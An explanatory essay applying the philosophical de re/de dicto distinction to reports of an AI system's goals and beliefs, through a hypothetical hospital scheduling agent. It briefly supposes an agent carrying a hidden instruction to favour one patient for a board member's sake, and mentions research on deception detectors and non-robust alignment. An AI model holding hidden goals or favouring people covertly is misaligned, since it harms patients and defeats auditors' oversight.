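# Whether an AI system's reported goals and beliefs are about particular people

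## Two readings of a report about what an AI system wants or believes

An attitude report is a sentence that states what someone believes, wants, hopes or intends. Developers and auditors now make such reports about AI systems, and many systems produce them about themselves. These reports often identify a person by a description, such as "the applicant with the lowest score". It is then unclear whether the belief or goal is about that particular person or about whoever fits the description. Philosophers call the first reading *de re* ("about the thing") and the second *de dicto* ("about what is said").

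A hypothetical hospital runs a scheduling agent, a program built on a language model, which reads patient records and decides the order of the day's treatments. Asked for its goal, the agent reports, "the patient at highest risk is treated first". On Tuesday the records give Ana Ruiz a risk score of 0.81 and Ben Okafor, the next highest, 0.64. The agent puts Ruiz at the top of the list. Asked whether the agent wants Ruiz treated first, a nurse would probably say yes without hesitating, but a lawyer who wants to know whether the system favoured Ruiz over Okafor needs a more careful answer.

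### The description inside and outside the attitude

On the de dicto reading, the description is part of the goal. The agent wants whoever is at highest risk to be treated first, and Ruiz is only the satisfier, the person who fits the description at the time. On the de re reading, the agent wants a particular person, Ruiz, to be treated first, and "the patient at highest risk" is just the speaker's way of identifying her. Graff, discussing a man who wants to be the mayor of Kenai, marks the same contrast with the phrases "whoever that person may turn out to be" and "that very person".

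Notation makes the difference easier to see. Let W[…] mean "the agent wants it to be the case that …" and B[…] mean "the agent believes that …". Let H(x) mean that x is the patient at highest risk, T(x) that x receives treatment first, and C(x) that x will need intensive care by evening. The phrase "(the x: H(x))" means "the one x such that x is the patient at highest risk".

| Reading | Goal | Belief |
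|---|---|---|
| De dicto | W[(the x: H(x)) T(x)] | B[(the x: H(x)) C(x)] |
| De re | (the x: H(x)) W[T(x)] | (the x: H(x)) B[C(x)] |

Only the position of the description changes. Inside the square brackets, it characterises what the agent wants or believes, while outside them it belongs to the speaker, who could equally have said "the woman in bed 9". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Problem* treats the speaker's freedom to choose how to refer to the person, whether or not the believer would accept that choice, as the hallmark of a de re report.

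Either reading can be true without the other. An agent that has not yet received Tuesday's scores may want the patient at highest risk to go first but have no goal about Ruiz. An agent with a hidden instruction to favour Ruiz, because her brother sits on the hospital board, may want her to go first without caring about risk. Both readings can also be true, if an agent with the general goal infers from the scores that Ruiz should go first and adopts that as a further goal.

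If Okafor's score rose to 0.90 at noon, the de dicto goal would require the agent to switch to Okafor, while a goal about Ruiz would not by itself require any change. However, an agent that adopted its goal about Ruiz only because of her score might drop that goal at noon, so switching to Okafor would not prove that the agent never had a goal about Ruiz.

The term "de re" can be confusing because philosophers use it in several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The De Re/De Dicto Distinction* separates a syntactic, a semantic and a metaphysical sense. A report is syntactically de re if a word outside the scope of the attitude verb governs a pronoun or variable inside that scope. It is semantically de re if replacing a term with another for the same thing can't change whether the report is true. It is metaphysically de re if it directly attributes a property to the thing itself,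 here the property of being someone the agent wants treated first. Anyone can produce a syntactically de re sentence by putting Ruiz's name at the front, but this changes nothing about the agent, so it doesn't help answer the lawyer's question.

### Believing that there are spies

The modern discussion goes back to Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*. His simplest example is "I want a sloop". The speaker may have a certain sloop in view, or may seek "mere relief from slooplessness". Quine called the reading with a particular boat relational and the other one notional. He found the contrast clearer still with belief. "Ralph believes that someone is a spy" can mean either of the following:

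- Notional: B[∃x Spy(x)], Ralph believes that there are spies.
- Relational: ∃x B[Spy(x)], there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

The sign ∃x means "there is at least one x such that". Most people believe that there are spies but don't suspect anyone in particular, so for them the notional report is true and the relational one is false. Only the relational belief would interest the police. Reports of wishes also have these two readings. If Witold wishes that someone were president, he may have a candidate in mind, or he may simply want his country to be governed by a president, whoever that is.

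The agent's goal differs from Quine's examples in containing "the" rather than "a" or "someone". Crawford (2008), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, argues that this difference matters. Someone can want a sloop but no particular one. But it makes no sense to say that a driver looking for the only exit from an underground car park is looking for the exit but no exit in particular. Crawford concludes that the search does relate the driver to a definite thing, even though he does not know where it is. By that reasoning, the scheduling agent might be related to Ruiz simply because she is the patient at highest risk.

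The comparison is imperfect because the car park has the same exit all day, while the description in the agent's standing goal fits a different person whenever the scores change. Crawford's warning is still useful. The de dicto reading of the agent's goal is "whoever that is", which is a weaker claim than "nobody in particular". Showing that the goal contains a description does not show that the agent has no relation to the person described.

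### Why a true identity does not carry the attitude across

Someone might argue that if an agent wants the patient at highest risk treated first, and that patient is Ana Ruiz, then the agent wants Ana Ruiz treated first. This argument replaces one expression with another that refers to the same thing. In most sentences, such a replacement doesn't affect whether the sentence is true. For example, Istanbul straddles Europe and Asia, and Istanbul is Constantinople, so Constantinople straddles Europe and Asia.

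In attitude reports, exchanging two names for the same person often seems to turn a truth into a falsehood. The standard case is Lois Lane, who believes that Superman can fly but does not know that he is her colleague Clark Kent. Exchanging the names yields "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly", which Lois would reject and most people would call false. Her ignorance explains why she does not draw the conclusion. But as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it does not explain how the rule could lead from truths to an apparent falsehood, since the rule never required Lois to know that Superman is Clark Kent.

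There are two main competing explanations. Gottlob Frege held that a name inside an attitude report stands for a way of thinking of its bearer, and Lois has two ways of thinking of one man. Philosophers in the tradition of Bertrand Russell reply that Lois does believe that Clark Kent can fly but would not put it in those words. The dispute is mainly about names. Many on both sides accept that descriptions are different, and that a general belief about whoever fits a description does not amount to a belief about the individual who does.

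Hospital records can put the agent in the same position as Lois. Suppose an ambulance crew registered Ruiz as "Unknown Female 3" before anyone found her papers, and this second record, which is mostly blank, has a score of 0.22. The agent now ranks Ruiz first and Unknown Female 3 near the bottom. Does it want this woman to go first or to wait?

Quine raised the same difficulty with a man called Ortcutt. Ralph has seen a man in a brown hat behaving suspiciously and believes he is a spy. He has also seen a grey-haired pillar of the community at the beach and believes he is not a spy. Unknown to Ralph, both are Ortcutt. Whether Ralph believes "him" to be a spy seems to depend on how one describes him. Quine inferred that "∃x B[Spy(x)]" makes no sense as written, because what it attributes to a man is supposed to be true of him however anyone describes him. He therefore recognised a further kind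 of belief, which relates Ralph, the property of being a spy, and Ortcutt. In this sense, Ralph believes both spyhood and non-spyhood of Ortcutt. Quine insisted that Ralph does not thereby believe a contradiction, since he never combines the two beliefs.

In *Quine*, Cohen (2008) describes a drawback of this repair. If Tom believes of Cicero that he denounced Catiline, we can't infer whether Tom would assent to the sentence "Cicero denounced Catiline". He may know the man only as Tully, or have no name for him. Likewise, we can't predict from a de re report about the scheduling agent which name the agent will print, and the agent's failure to print "Ana Ruiz" does not refute the report.

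### Moving "someone" to the front

A separate mistake, which involves no names, is to infer from "the agent believes that someone is in danger" that "there is someone whom the agent believes to be in danger". Aloni's *Individual Concepts in Modal Predicate Logic* sets out the standard account of why this inference fails. The account represents a believer's state as the set of possibilities compatible with everything they believe. A belief report is true if the belief it attributes is true in all of those possibilities.

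Suppose that an alarm reaches the agent without a bed number, and that the agent can rule out everyone except Ruiz and Okafor. Two possibilities remain. In one of them Ruiz is in danger and Okafor is not; in the other it is the reverse. Someone is in danger in both, so B[∃x Danger(x)] is true. No single patient is in danger in both, so ∃x B[Danger(x)] is false. The inference in the opposite direction is safe: if there is a patient who is in danger in every possibility, then every possibility contains a patient in danger. (This assumes, as Aloni does, that the same individuals exist in all of them.)

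Aloni also describes a believer who is wrong about who fits a description. Ralph believes that the president of Russia is bald, but he thinks the president is still Yeltsin when it is Putin. An agent working from Monday's file could make the same mistake if Okafor had the highest score on Monday. Its goal would still be that the patient at highest risk goes first, and the satisfier would still be Ruiz, but the agent would put Okafor at the top. If such an agent has a goal about a particular person, that person is more plausibly Okafor than Ruiz.

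People often ignore this distinction in everyday speech. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined a commanding officer who says that he wants the shortest member of the platoon to go first tomorrow, without knowing who that is. The captain, who does know, tells Smith, "The CO wants you to go first." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this remark sounds natural simply because Smith is the person whose going first would satisfy the officer's wish. The nurse who answers "yes" about Ruiz may be claiming no more than this. Whether the captain's remark is strictly true depends on when we can legitimately move from an attitude stated with a description or name to an attitude toward the individual it picks out. This inference is called exportation.

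### Four sources of an attribution

So far we have taken the agent's goal as given. In practice, people attribute goals and beliefs to AI systems based on four kinds of evidence, and each kind has different implications for the question about Ruiz.

**The system's own statement.** Under the principle Saul Kripke named Disquotation, as given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports*, a person who sincerely, reflectively and competently accepts a sentence believes what it expresses. For a language model, each of those three conditions is open to doubt. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found that other models' self-descriptions predicted a given model's behaviour better than its own did (0.35 against 0.24 on the study's measure). Names raise a further difficulty, because an agent that prints "I want Ana Ruiz treated first" may only have looked up who currently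 has the highest score and inserted that person's name.

**Behaviour.** *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Robert Stalnaker's definition, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On such a view, choices are better evidence of desire than statements are. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) made twenty models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose, because a model can state a preference without having to act on it. But behaviour can mislead too. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that a model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as a cue to play a role. In the hospital case, both readings predict Tuesday's schedule, so the schedule can't show which is right.

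The **training objective** is the quantity that training pushes the system to increase or reduce, for example the harm done by delayed treatment. It typically mentions risk and time, and it will not mention Ruiz because the developers fixed it before she came to the hospital. This does not establish that the agent's goal is de dicto, since a system need not end up with its training objective as its goal, and what it learns in one setting may not carry over to another. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) reports a finding by Kutasov and colleagues that alignment from standard training on human feedback in chat is not robust outside the training conditions.

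Researchers can measure a network's internal states by training a probe, a small classifier that reads information from the network's activity. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a network trained on the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activity which squares held which pieces, and when researchers altered the activity to encode a white piece in place of a black one, the network's moves changed to match. That is fairly good evidence of something like a belief about the board. Chalmers adds that probing does not obviously extend to goals. A probe that detects Ruiz in the scheduling agent would show that the network carries information about her, but not whether the agent wants anything for her.

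### The order of the questions

The question about Ruiz therefore divides into several, best taken in order. The first is whether the de dicto report entails the de re one, since no further evidence would be needed if it did. If it does not, the next questions are whether the agent has a goal or belief at all, which philosophers dispute for AI systems generally, and whether that goal or belief belongs to the model or to some larger system. If the goal or belief exists, something must tie it to Ruiz in particular, such as her name, her record or the agent's past dealings with her. The answers to these questions show what to look for in the network's representations and in its behaviour when names, scores and patients change. Any conclusion about the agent and Ana Ruiz depends on those findings, which may not single out any one person.

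## When a description may be exchanged for the person who fits it

A model with two possibilities is enough to prove that the de dicto report does not entail the de re one. At six on Tuesday morning, the scheduling agent has the hospital's rules but not the day's scores. It believes that the patient at highest risk needs a bed, and that this patient is either Ana Ruiz or Ben Okafor. Its beliefs are therefore compatible with two worlds, or complete ways things might be, and World 1 is the actual one.

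| | At highest risk | Needs a bed | "The patient at highest risk needs a bed" | "Ruiz needs a bed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 (actual) | Ruiz | Ruiz only | True | True |
| World 2 | Okafor | Okafor only | True | False |

In both worlds, the patient at highest risk needs a bed, so the agent believes that the patient at highest risk needs a bed. Ruiz is in fact that patient. But she doesn't need a bed in World 2, and since the agent can't rule out World 2, it does not believe of Ruiz that she needs one. The premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the inference is invalid.

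The same method works for related inferences. In the table below, N(x) means that x needs a bed. The name "Ruiz" stands for the same woman in every world, so B[N(Ruiz)] is a belief about her in particular.

| Premises | Conclusion | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
| B[(the x: H(x)) N(x)]; Ruiz is in fact at highest risk | B[N(Ruiz)] | No |
| B[(the x: H(x)) N(x)]; B[H(Ruiz)] | B[N(Ruiz)] | Yes |
| B[N(Ruiz)]; Ruiz is in fact at highest risk | (the x: H(x)) B[N(x)] | Yes |
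| B[N(Ruiz)]; Ruiz is in fact at highest risk | B[(the x: H(x)) N(x)] | No |
| W[(the x: H(x)) T(x)]; B[H(Ruiz)] | W[T(Ruiz)] | Disputed |

The top two rows differ only in whether Ruiz is in fact at highest risk or the agent believes she is. Once the agent reads the scores, it rules out World 2, and in every remaining world Ruiz is the patient at highest risk and needs a bed. In the third row, a nurse reporting a belief that the agent already has about Ruiz may describe Ruiz in any way. The fourth row fails because the agent might believe that Ruiz needs a bed for a broken hip while thinking that Okafor is at highest risk and already has a bed.

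So adding B[H(Ruiz)] repairs the argument. But B[H(Ruiz)] is itself a belief about Ruiz. The repair therefore explains how an agent with one such belief can acquire another, but not how the agent acquired the first. Much of the literature on exportation is about finding a condition that does not already assume a belief about the person.

### The shortest spy

Quine at first thought that no further condition was necessary. From Ralph's belief that the man in the brown hat is a spy, he inferred that Ralph believes of that man that he is a spy, and in 1956 he took this step to be valid in general. Kaplan (1968), in *Quantifying In*, worked out where it leads:

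1. Ralph believes that there are spies.
2. He also believes that they differ in height, so he believes that the shortest spy is a spy.
3. There is in fact exactly one shortest spy. By exportation, Ralph believes of that person that he or she is a spy.
4. Therefore, there is someone whom Ralph believes to be a spy.

Step 1 attributes only Quine's notional belief to Ralph, while step 4 attributes the relational one, and Ralph got from the first to the second by thinking about height. Kaplan remarks that the FBI would not be interested in Ralph's conviction that no two spies are the same height.

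The exchange goes wrong here because "the shortest spy is a spy" is close to a truth of logic, which nobody needs evidence to believe, while believing that the person who fits the description is a spy does take evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difference in what is possible. It is impossible that the shortest spy is not a spy, but the person who is in fact the shortest spy might never have gone into espionage.

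The problem remains even when the belief is not trivial. Kaplan supposes that Ralph believes all members of the American Communist Party are spies but knows none of them. Ralph's belief that the shortest member is a spy could then be false, but he still has no suspect. The description doesn't have to use height either. No two people can be born at exactly the same place and time, so anyone can devise an ordering of births and think of the spy who comes first in it.

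Quine therefore could not keep both exportation and the "vast" difference he had seen between believing that there are spies and suspecting somebody in particular. According to *A notorious affair called exportation* (Burdick, 1991), he gave up exportation after an argument of Jaakko Hintikka's, which Sleigh also urged, convinced him of the conflict. The same problem arises for the hospital's agent. At six in the morning, it believes that the patient at highest risk needs a bed. If exportation is valid, it already believes of Ruiz that she needs a bed, although it has received nothing from or about her.

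### Accepting the consequence

Some philosophers keep exportation and accept its consequence in the case of the shortest spy. Roderick Chisholm named their view *latitudinarianism*, on which it is easy to have a belief about someone. Ernest Sosa gave it an exact form in 1970: S believes of x that it is F if and only if there is a term α that denotes x, and S believes that α is F. Chisholm himself is not clearly a latitudinarian, since he restricted which terms a speaker may export.

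The definition only works if α belongs to the believer's own way of thinking. Tayebi (2019), in *Against Kripke on Unrestricted Exportation*, notes that Sosa was careful about this. We can correctly say that a pope's classmates believed the future pope would not amount to much, even though none of them thought of him as the future pope. Sosa therefore counted only beliefs that the believer could correctly express with the sentence "α is F". An auditor has to take the same care with AI systems. It can be acceptable to say "The agent believes that the patient at highest risk needs a bed" even if "at highest risk" is the auditor's own description, but then the sentence isn't yet a premise for exportation.

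In *Associative Exportation*, a chapter in *Philosophical Approaches to Language and Communication* (edited by Stalmaszczyk and Hinton, 2022), Tomasz Zyglewicz gives several reasons for accepting unrestricted exportation. The view is simple, and it explains de re belief in terms of de dicto belief and denotation, which philosophers understand comparatively well. Its rivals require some special acquaintance with the object, and attempts to define acquaintance through knowledge or causes have met counterexamples. Unrestricted exportation also fits casual speech, such as the captain's remark to Smith.

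Latitudinarians say that step 4 in the shortest-spy case is true but misleading. Someone who tells the police that there is a person Ralph believes to be a spy suggests that Ralph has evidence, and the police would be annoyed to learn that Ralph was thinking about heights. Burdick wrote of a man who claims to know something about the oldest spy and, when questioned, answers that the oldest spy is a spy. We would think the man a buffoon, but this would not show that he had misused the language.

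That defence has some force, because a statement can be useless or misleading and still be true. But it only helps if the statements that exportation generates are merely uninformative, and Saul Kripke argued in 2011 that they are much worse than that.

### Kripke's argument

Kripke needs only a subject with at least one false belief. Suppose that Ralph believes, correctly or not, that Kim Philby is a spy, and let p be something false that Ralph believes. Kripke then constructs a description that fits Philby if p is true and fits the Eiffel Tower if p is false. Call it D. The argument, which Tayebi and Zyglewicz both reproduce, runs as follows:

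1. Ralph believes that p, so he takes D to pick out Philby.
2. Since he believes that Philby is a spy, he also believes that D is a spy.
3. But p is false, so D in fact denotes the Eiffel Tower.
4. By unrestricted exportation, Ralph believes of the Eiffel Tower that it is a spy.

The argument would also work with a truth that Ralph rejects, if the two halves of the description were swapped. Any object that Ralph can identify could replace the Eiffel Tower, and any belief he has about Philby could replace the belief that Philby is a spy. Ralph would therefore believe of everything he can identify whatever he believes of Philby. *Review of Philosophical Troubles* (Yablo 2013) gives the example of J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, who turns out to believe of himself that he is a Russian spy.

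In the hospital case, the argument would make audits worthless. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that the lift is working, and also believes that Okafor can safely wait. It will then accept that "the patient who is Okafor if the lift is working, and Ruiz if it is not" can safely wait. Because the lift is not working, this description denotes Ruiz, so by the argument the agent believes of Ruiz that she can safely wait. An auditor could use the same reasoning on any system with one false belief, taking whatever it believed about one person and attributing to it the same belief about anyone else.

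One could object that no one has beliefs as contrived as the one in step 2. As Zyglewicz explains it, Kripke replies that people can believe things that have never crossed their minds. We can truly say that Ralph believes something if he would sincerely assent to it on reflection, and he would assent to "D is a spy". Latitudinarians can't easily reject this reply, since few people have ever consciously thought about the shortest spy.

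Tayebi defends unrestricted exportation differently. He compares Kripke's case with a party at which Ralph sees Philby holding a martini glass and says, "The man drinking a martini is a spy." Philby's glass contains water. The only man drinking a martini is Jerry, whom Ralph has never heard of. Tayebi thinks Ralph plainly has no belief about Jerry, and that exportation is plainly not the source of the problem. He relies on Keith Donnellan's distinction between using a description attributively, to talk about whoever fits it, and using it referentially, to indicate someone the speaker already has in mind. If the reporter uses "the man drinking a martini" attributively, the premise is false, because Ralph had no general belief about whoever was drinking one. If the reporter uses it referentially, the phrase refers to Philby both before and after exportation. The same two readings are available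 for D, and it doesn't follow on either that Ralph believes the Eiffel Tower to be a spy. Tayebi adds that if Ralph does have a general belief about whatever fits D, the case is another version of the shortest spy, odder than the original but no more damaging to exportation.

Zyglewicz is unconvinced. Tayebi's reply assumes that nobody would regard the martini case as a counterexample, but Sosa himself thought the case needed an answer. The reply also depends on Ralph's having Philby in mind independently of D, but latitudinarians are trying to explain what having someone in mind consists in. The lawyer can't use this reply either, because the lawyer is trying to find out whether the agent has Ruiz in mind.

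Sosa's 1995 answer comes closer to solving the difficulty. He proposed that a person's descriptions form groups, each made up of descriptions the person takes to pick out the same individual. Some descriptions in a group depend on others. Ralph believes that the martini drinker is a spy because he believes that the man in front of him is one. Only the descriptions that don't depend on others help to determine whom the whole group is about. At the party these pick out Philby, so "the man drinking a martini" is also about Philby. Sosa called this associative aboutness, but he also kept unrestricted exportation, so his account still allows the belief about the Eiffel Tower.

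Zyglewicz gives up that last part. He allows exportation only to the individual whom a description is associatively about. D depends on "Philby", so Ralph's belief can be exported to Philby but not to the Eiffel Tower. This restriction also gives a sensible result when the agent works from Monday's file, in which Okafor has the highest score. The agent's description "the patient at highest risk" then depends on an entry in Okafor's record, so its belief is about Okafor, even though Ruiz fits the description.

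The proposal is less successful with the shortest spy. The description "the shortest spy" depends on nothing else, so under the proposal it counts as being about the shortest spy. Zyglewicz suggests that aboutness comes in degrees, so that a belief resting on many independent descriptions is strongly about someone, while Ralph's belief is only very weakly about the shortest spy. This describes the difference between the cases reasonably well, but the police and the lawyer would still not know how strongly a belief must be about someone for their purposes.

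### Kaplan's conditions on names

Kaplan thought a better account had to give the believer a larger role. Whether "the shortest spy" denotes someone depends on the language and on the heights of spies, not on anything about Ralph. All English speakers have roughly the same descriptions available, so if denotation were enough, they would all have beliefs about the same people. Kaplan wanted a relation between Ralph, a name and a person, where "name" covers descriptions as well as proper names.

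He explained this relation through pictures. A photograph may resemble a person without being of that person, as happens with twins, and it may be of someone it does not resemble at all. Whom a picture is "of" depends on how it came about, not on what it looks like. A police artist's drawing is of the criminal the witnesses saw, even if the likeness is very poor. A drawing of Santa Claus based on a poem is of nobody, even if many people dress up to match it. Pictures also vary in vividness, which depends on how much detail they contain, not on whether they are of anyone.

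The three features carry over to names. On this account, a name α represents a person x to Ralph if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Denotation.** The name denotes x, meaning that x fits it.
- **Origin.** It is a name of x for Ralph, meaning that x played a significant part in the events through which Ralph acquired it.
- **Vividness.** It is sufficiently vivid, meaning that it gives Ralph a rich enough conception of x, of the sort he might have of someone he knows.

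Ralph then believes of Ortcutt that he is a spy if some name that represents Ortcutt to Ralph can fill the gap in "… is a spy" to make a sentence that Ralph believes. In symbols, with R for "represents":

∃α [R(α, Ortcutt, Ralph) ∧ Ralph believes "α is a spy"]

The origin condition rules out exchanging "the shortest spy" for the person who fits it, because that person has had no effect on Ralph, who made up the description. The condition also prevents people from gaining beliefs about someone just by naming whoever fits a description. Kaplan imagines someone who names the first child of the twenty-second century "Newman 1", and denies that this ceremony would give anyone beliefs about the child.

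Origin and denotation together are still not enough. When Sherlock Holmes examines a murder victim, the murderer has already affected him through the body, so his description "the murderer" both denotes the murderer and has the right origin. If that were enough, there would be someone whom Holmes believes to be the murderer as soon as he knew there had been a murder. But saying that there is such a person suggests that an arrest should follow. On Kaplan's account, Holmes has such a belief only once the evidence has made his description vivid enough.

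The denotation condition has its own problem. Our fullest conceptions of people usually contain errors, and a description that includes an error may fit nobody. Kaplan proposes removing the errors and asking whether what remains is still vivid. This seems right for medical records, since a wrong postcode in Ruiz's record should not prevent the agent from having beliefs about her.

The account also helps with Ruiz's two records, one under her own name and one under "Unknown Female 3". Suppose that someone says, "The agent does not believe of this woman that she needs a bed." There are two ways to take this, and a notation that leaves out names hides the difference:

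- ∃α [R(α, Ruiz, agent) ∧ ¬(agent believes "α needs a bed")]
- ¬∃α [R(α, Ruiz, agent) ∧ agent believes "α needs a bed"]

The upper formula means that the agent lacks the belief under at least one name, and the lower one means that it lacks the belief under every name. If both records represent Ruiz to the agent, the upper formula is true because of the Unknown Female 3 record, and the lower one is false because of the record in her own name. A lawyer who hears only that the agent "did not believe she needed a bed" could easily conclude, wrongly, that it lacked the belief under every name. Kaplan insists that no plausible standard of vividness can rule out all such cases. The Unknown Female 3 record might be excluded as not vivid because it is mostly blank, but the ambulance crew could have filled it with detail.

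Vividness is the least satisfactory of the conditions. Kaplan admits that it is a matter of degree and depends partly on interests, and that he cares more about separating the notions than about settling exactly when exportation is valid. Origin is more definite, and we can investigate it in a computer system by tracing where an entry came from. How such a history connects a word to a person is a large question in the theory of reference.

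### Knowing who someone is

In *Intensions Revisited* (1977), Quine asked for a further premise in place of a special kind of name. To get from "Ralph believes that the a is F" to a belief about a particular person, there must be someone whom Ralph believes to be the a:

∃x B[x = the a]

In other words, Ralph must have an opinion about who the a is. Hintikka had made a similar demand. This requirement rules out the exchange for "the shortest spy", since Ralph has no opinion about who that is. It also rules out the exchange in the hospital at six in the morning, because the agent believes that someone is at highest risk, but there is nobody whom it believes to be that patient. The premise is a general form of B[H(Ruiz)], which repaired the argument in the second row of the table of inferences.

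However, Quine did not think this gave de re belief a firm foundation, because what counts as knowing who someone is depends on why one is asking. Someone who asks who a man is may want to learn his name, what he looks like or what he does for a living, depending on what they already know. A porter who knows that the next patient is "the woman in bed 9" knows who she is for the purpose of moving her, but a pharmacist needs her record number. Quine concluded that the notion of knowing who someone is has no content without a context, and that de re belief therefore has none either.

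Aloni shows how logic can accommodate this dependence by letting the truth of a de re report vary with how individuals are being identified when someone makes the report. In the hospital model, if we identify patients as Ruiz and Okafor, no patient needs a bed in both worlds, so there is nobody whom the agent believes to need one. If we instead identify them as the patients at highest and second highest risk, the patient at highest risk needs a bed in both worlds, so there is somebody whom it believes to need one. Exportation of "the patient at highest risk" thus fails in the first context and succeeds in the second. Identifying patients by rank is reasonable in a discussion of how many beds to reserve, but not in a lawsuit over the treatment of Ana Ruiz.

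Sosa held that exportation never leads from truth to falsehood, and that context only affects whether the result is sensible to say. His captain can tell Smith that the officer wants him to go first, because Smith needs to know to get ready. The same words would mislead if Smith later complained that the officer had a grudge against him. Kripke dismissed this sort of explanation as a "pragmatic wastebasket", into which philosophers throw any counterexample they dislike. Da Costa takes a position about halfway between them, giving a pragmatic account of exportation based on the believer's cognitive abilities rather than on rules of polite conversation.

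Quine's version is more useful to the lawyer than Sosa's. On Quine's version, context helps determine whether the de re report is true, so the lawyer can state which way of identifying patients matters and ask for evidence about that. On Sosa's, the report is true in every context and merely unhelpful in some, so the claim that the agent wanted Ruiz in particular to go first is true from the outset, and anything of interest to the lawyer is a separate question.

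As Yablo presents him, Kripke rejects unrestricted exportation and sees no need for a better rule for deriving de re beliefs from de dicto ones. People use the distinction every day outside philosophy. A suspect, for example, is someone the authorities think might have committed the crime. Guy Burgess, a British diplomat who spied for the Soviet Union, became a suspect when Hoover went from thinking only that someone might have warned Donald Maclean, another spy, to thinking that Burgess might have done so. We can't say exactly what that change consists in, but we still use the distinction, just as we distinguish knowledge from belief without being able to say exactly what turns one into the other.

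Yablo adds a comparison from mathematics. A function is computable if there is a mechanical way to determine its value for any input. The phrase "the number that is the value of this function" always denotes the right number, but giving it as the answer to every input doesn't compute the function, because it doesn't determine which number that is. Similarly, an agent that answers "Who goes first?" with "the patient at highest risk" has denoted Ruiz without determining that the patient is Ruiz.

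Kripke's position is attractive where people have long experience of judging cases, as they do with suspects. Police officers can rely on shared knowledge of how people come to suspect one another. The position offers less to someone judging a scheduling agent, because there is no comparable knowledge of how language models come to have goals about patients.

### Goals, and descriptions that belong to the reporter

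Goals raise an additional problem, which is why the last row of the table of inferences reads "Disputed". Even if the agent wants the patient at highest risk to go first and believes, after the scores arrive, that Ruiz is that patient, it may not follow that it wants Ruiz to go first. Similarly, a member of a hiring committee who sincerely wants the best candidate to get the job might come to believe that the best candidate is her old rival, and still not want her rival to get it. Quine's further premise is true of her, since there is someone whom she believes to be the best candidate, but it establishes only what she believes about that person, not what she wants.

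Some theories of the word "want" imply the opposite. On these theories, a person wants whatever happens in the best of the situations they believe possible. Ruiz is at highest risk in every situation the agent believes possible, so she goes first in the best of them, and the agent therefore wants her to go first. This is a legitimate use of the word, but the want lasts only as long as the agent believes Ruiz is at highest risk, and Okafor's new score at noon would end it.

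Some reports also have a reading that is neither de re nor de dicto. In her thesis *The Linguistic Description of Opaque Contexts* (1970), the linguist Janet Dean Fodor considered sentences such as "Charley wants to buy a coat like Bill's". Charley may want to match Bill, so that any coat like Bill's will do (de dicto). Or he may want a particular coat he saw in a shop window, which the speaker describes as like Bill's (de re). But the sentence can also be true if Charley wants a green loden coat, no particular one, and has no idea that Bill owns one. "Like Bill's" is then the speaker's description, as on the de re reading, but there is no particular coat that Charley wants, as on the de dicto reading.

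The notation used so far cannot express this third reading, because moving a description outside the brackets also moves its "a" or "the". Fodor's example shows that whether the person wants a particular thing is independent of whose description it is.

Auditors could easily confuse the third reading with the de re reading. Suppose that one bed becomes free in the afternoon, and the agent wants it to go to any patient with a score above 0.60. By chance, the patients above 0.60 that day are exactly those who came through the hospital's private clinic. A journalist reports, "The agent wants a private patient to get the bed." This is true on the third reading, even though the agent may have no information about who pays and has no favourite among these patients. An auditor who finds that "private patient" does not occur in the agent's goal has ruled out the de dicto reading, but would be wrong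 to conclude that the agent must therefore want some particular patient to have the bed.

The same can happen with descriptions that begin with "the". If the patient at highest risk is always the one whose treatment costs most, someone might report that the agent wants the patient with the most expensive treatment to be treated first. The reporter chose that description, and the agent's goal is still that whoever is at highest risk be treated first.

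### The scheduling agent before and after the scores

The table shows what each position requires before we can conclude that the agent wants Ruiz in particular to be treated first. It compares six in the morning, when the agent has only its standing goal, with eight, when it has read Ruiz's record and her score of 0.81.

| Position | Missing at six | Missing at eight |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted exportation | Nothing | Nothing |
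| Exportation by associative aboutness | Nothing, though the goal is only weakly about Ruiz | Nothing, if the agent has read today's file |
| Name with the right origin and enough detail | Any such name of Ruiz | A goal stated with that name |
| Opinion about who the patient is | A patient whom the agent believes to be at highest risk | A step from this belief to a goal |
| No general rule | Direct evidence of a goal about Ruiz | Direct evidence of a goal about Ruiz |

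Unrestricted exportation has an awkward result. At noon, when Okafor's condition makes him the patient at highest risk, the agent stops having a goal about Ruiz and starts having one about Okafor. This happens even if nobody has told the agent, and its records, calculations and output haven't changed. A latitudinarian can accept this, but a goal that comes and goes without any change in the agent can't explain why the agent put Ruiz first. The lawyer, who wants to know whether the system favoured her, is asking for that kind of explanation.

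On the view that a belief about a particular patient requires an opinion about who the patient is, the scores give the agent such a belief. An agent that can give the patient's name, record number and bed has an opinion that is good enough for most purposes. The hiring committee example shows why this may not be enough for a goal to be about a particular person.

Kaplan's conditions are the most informative about what happens at eight. The phrase "the patient at highest risk" in the standing goal comes from the hospital's instructions, which Ruiz had no part in writing, and the agent's reading her record does not change that. The agent got the name "Ana Ruiz" from results that a nurse typed after examining her. If the agent then adopts a plan to treat Ana Ruiz first, its goal contains a name that meets the origin condition, and the detail in her record may make the name vivid enough. If it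 merely sorts the records by score and prints the top result, her name appears on the schedule but was never part of a goal.

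## Whether the report shows a belief or goal, and whose

Neither reading of the report about the scheduling agent can be true unless the agent has a goal. A few lines of code that sort patients by risk score would produce the same schedule on Tuesday, with Ana Ruiz at the top, and few people would say that this code wants anything. If the agent is no different, "the agent wants the patient at highest risk treated first" is false on either reading, and there is no need to ask whether it wants Ruiz in particular to go first. Philosophers disagree about what more a system needs in order to have beliefs or goals. Some consider how well attributing them to the system predicts its behaviour, others consider what goes on inside it, and some doubt that language models have beliefs or goals at all.

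### What counts as having a belief or goal

On one version of *interpretationism*, a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes this version from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman.

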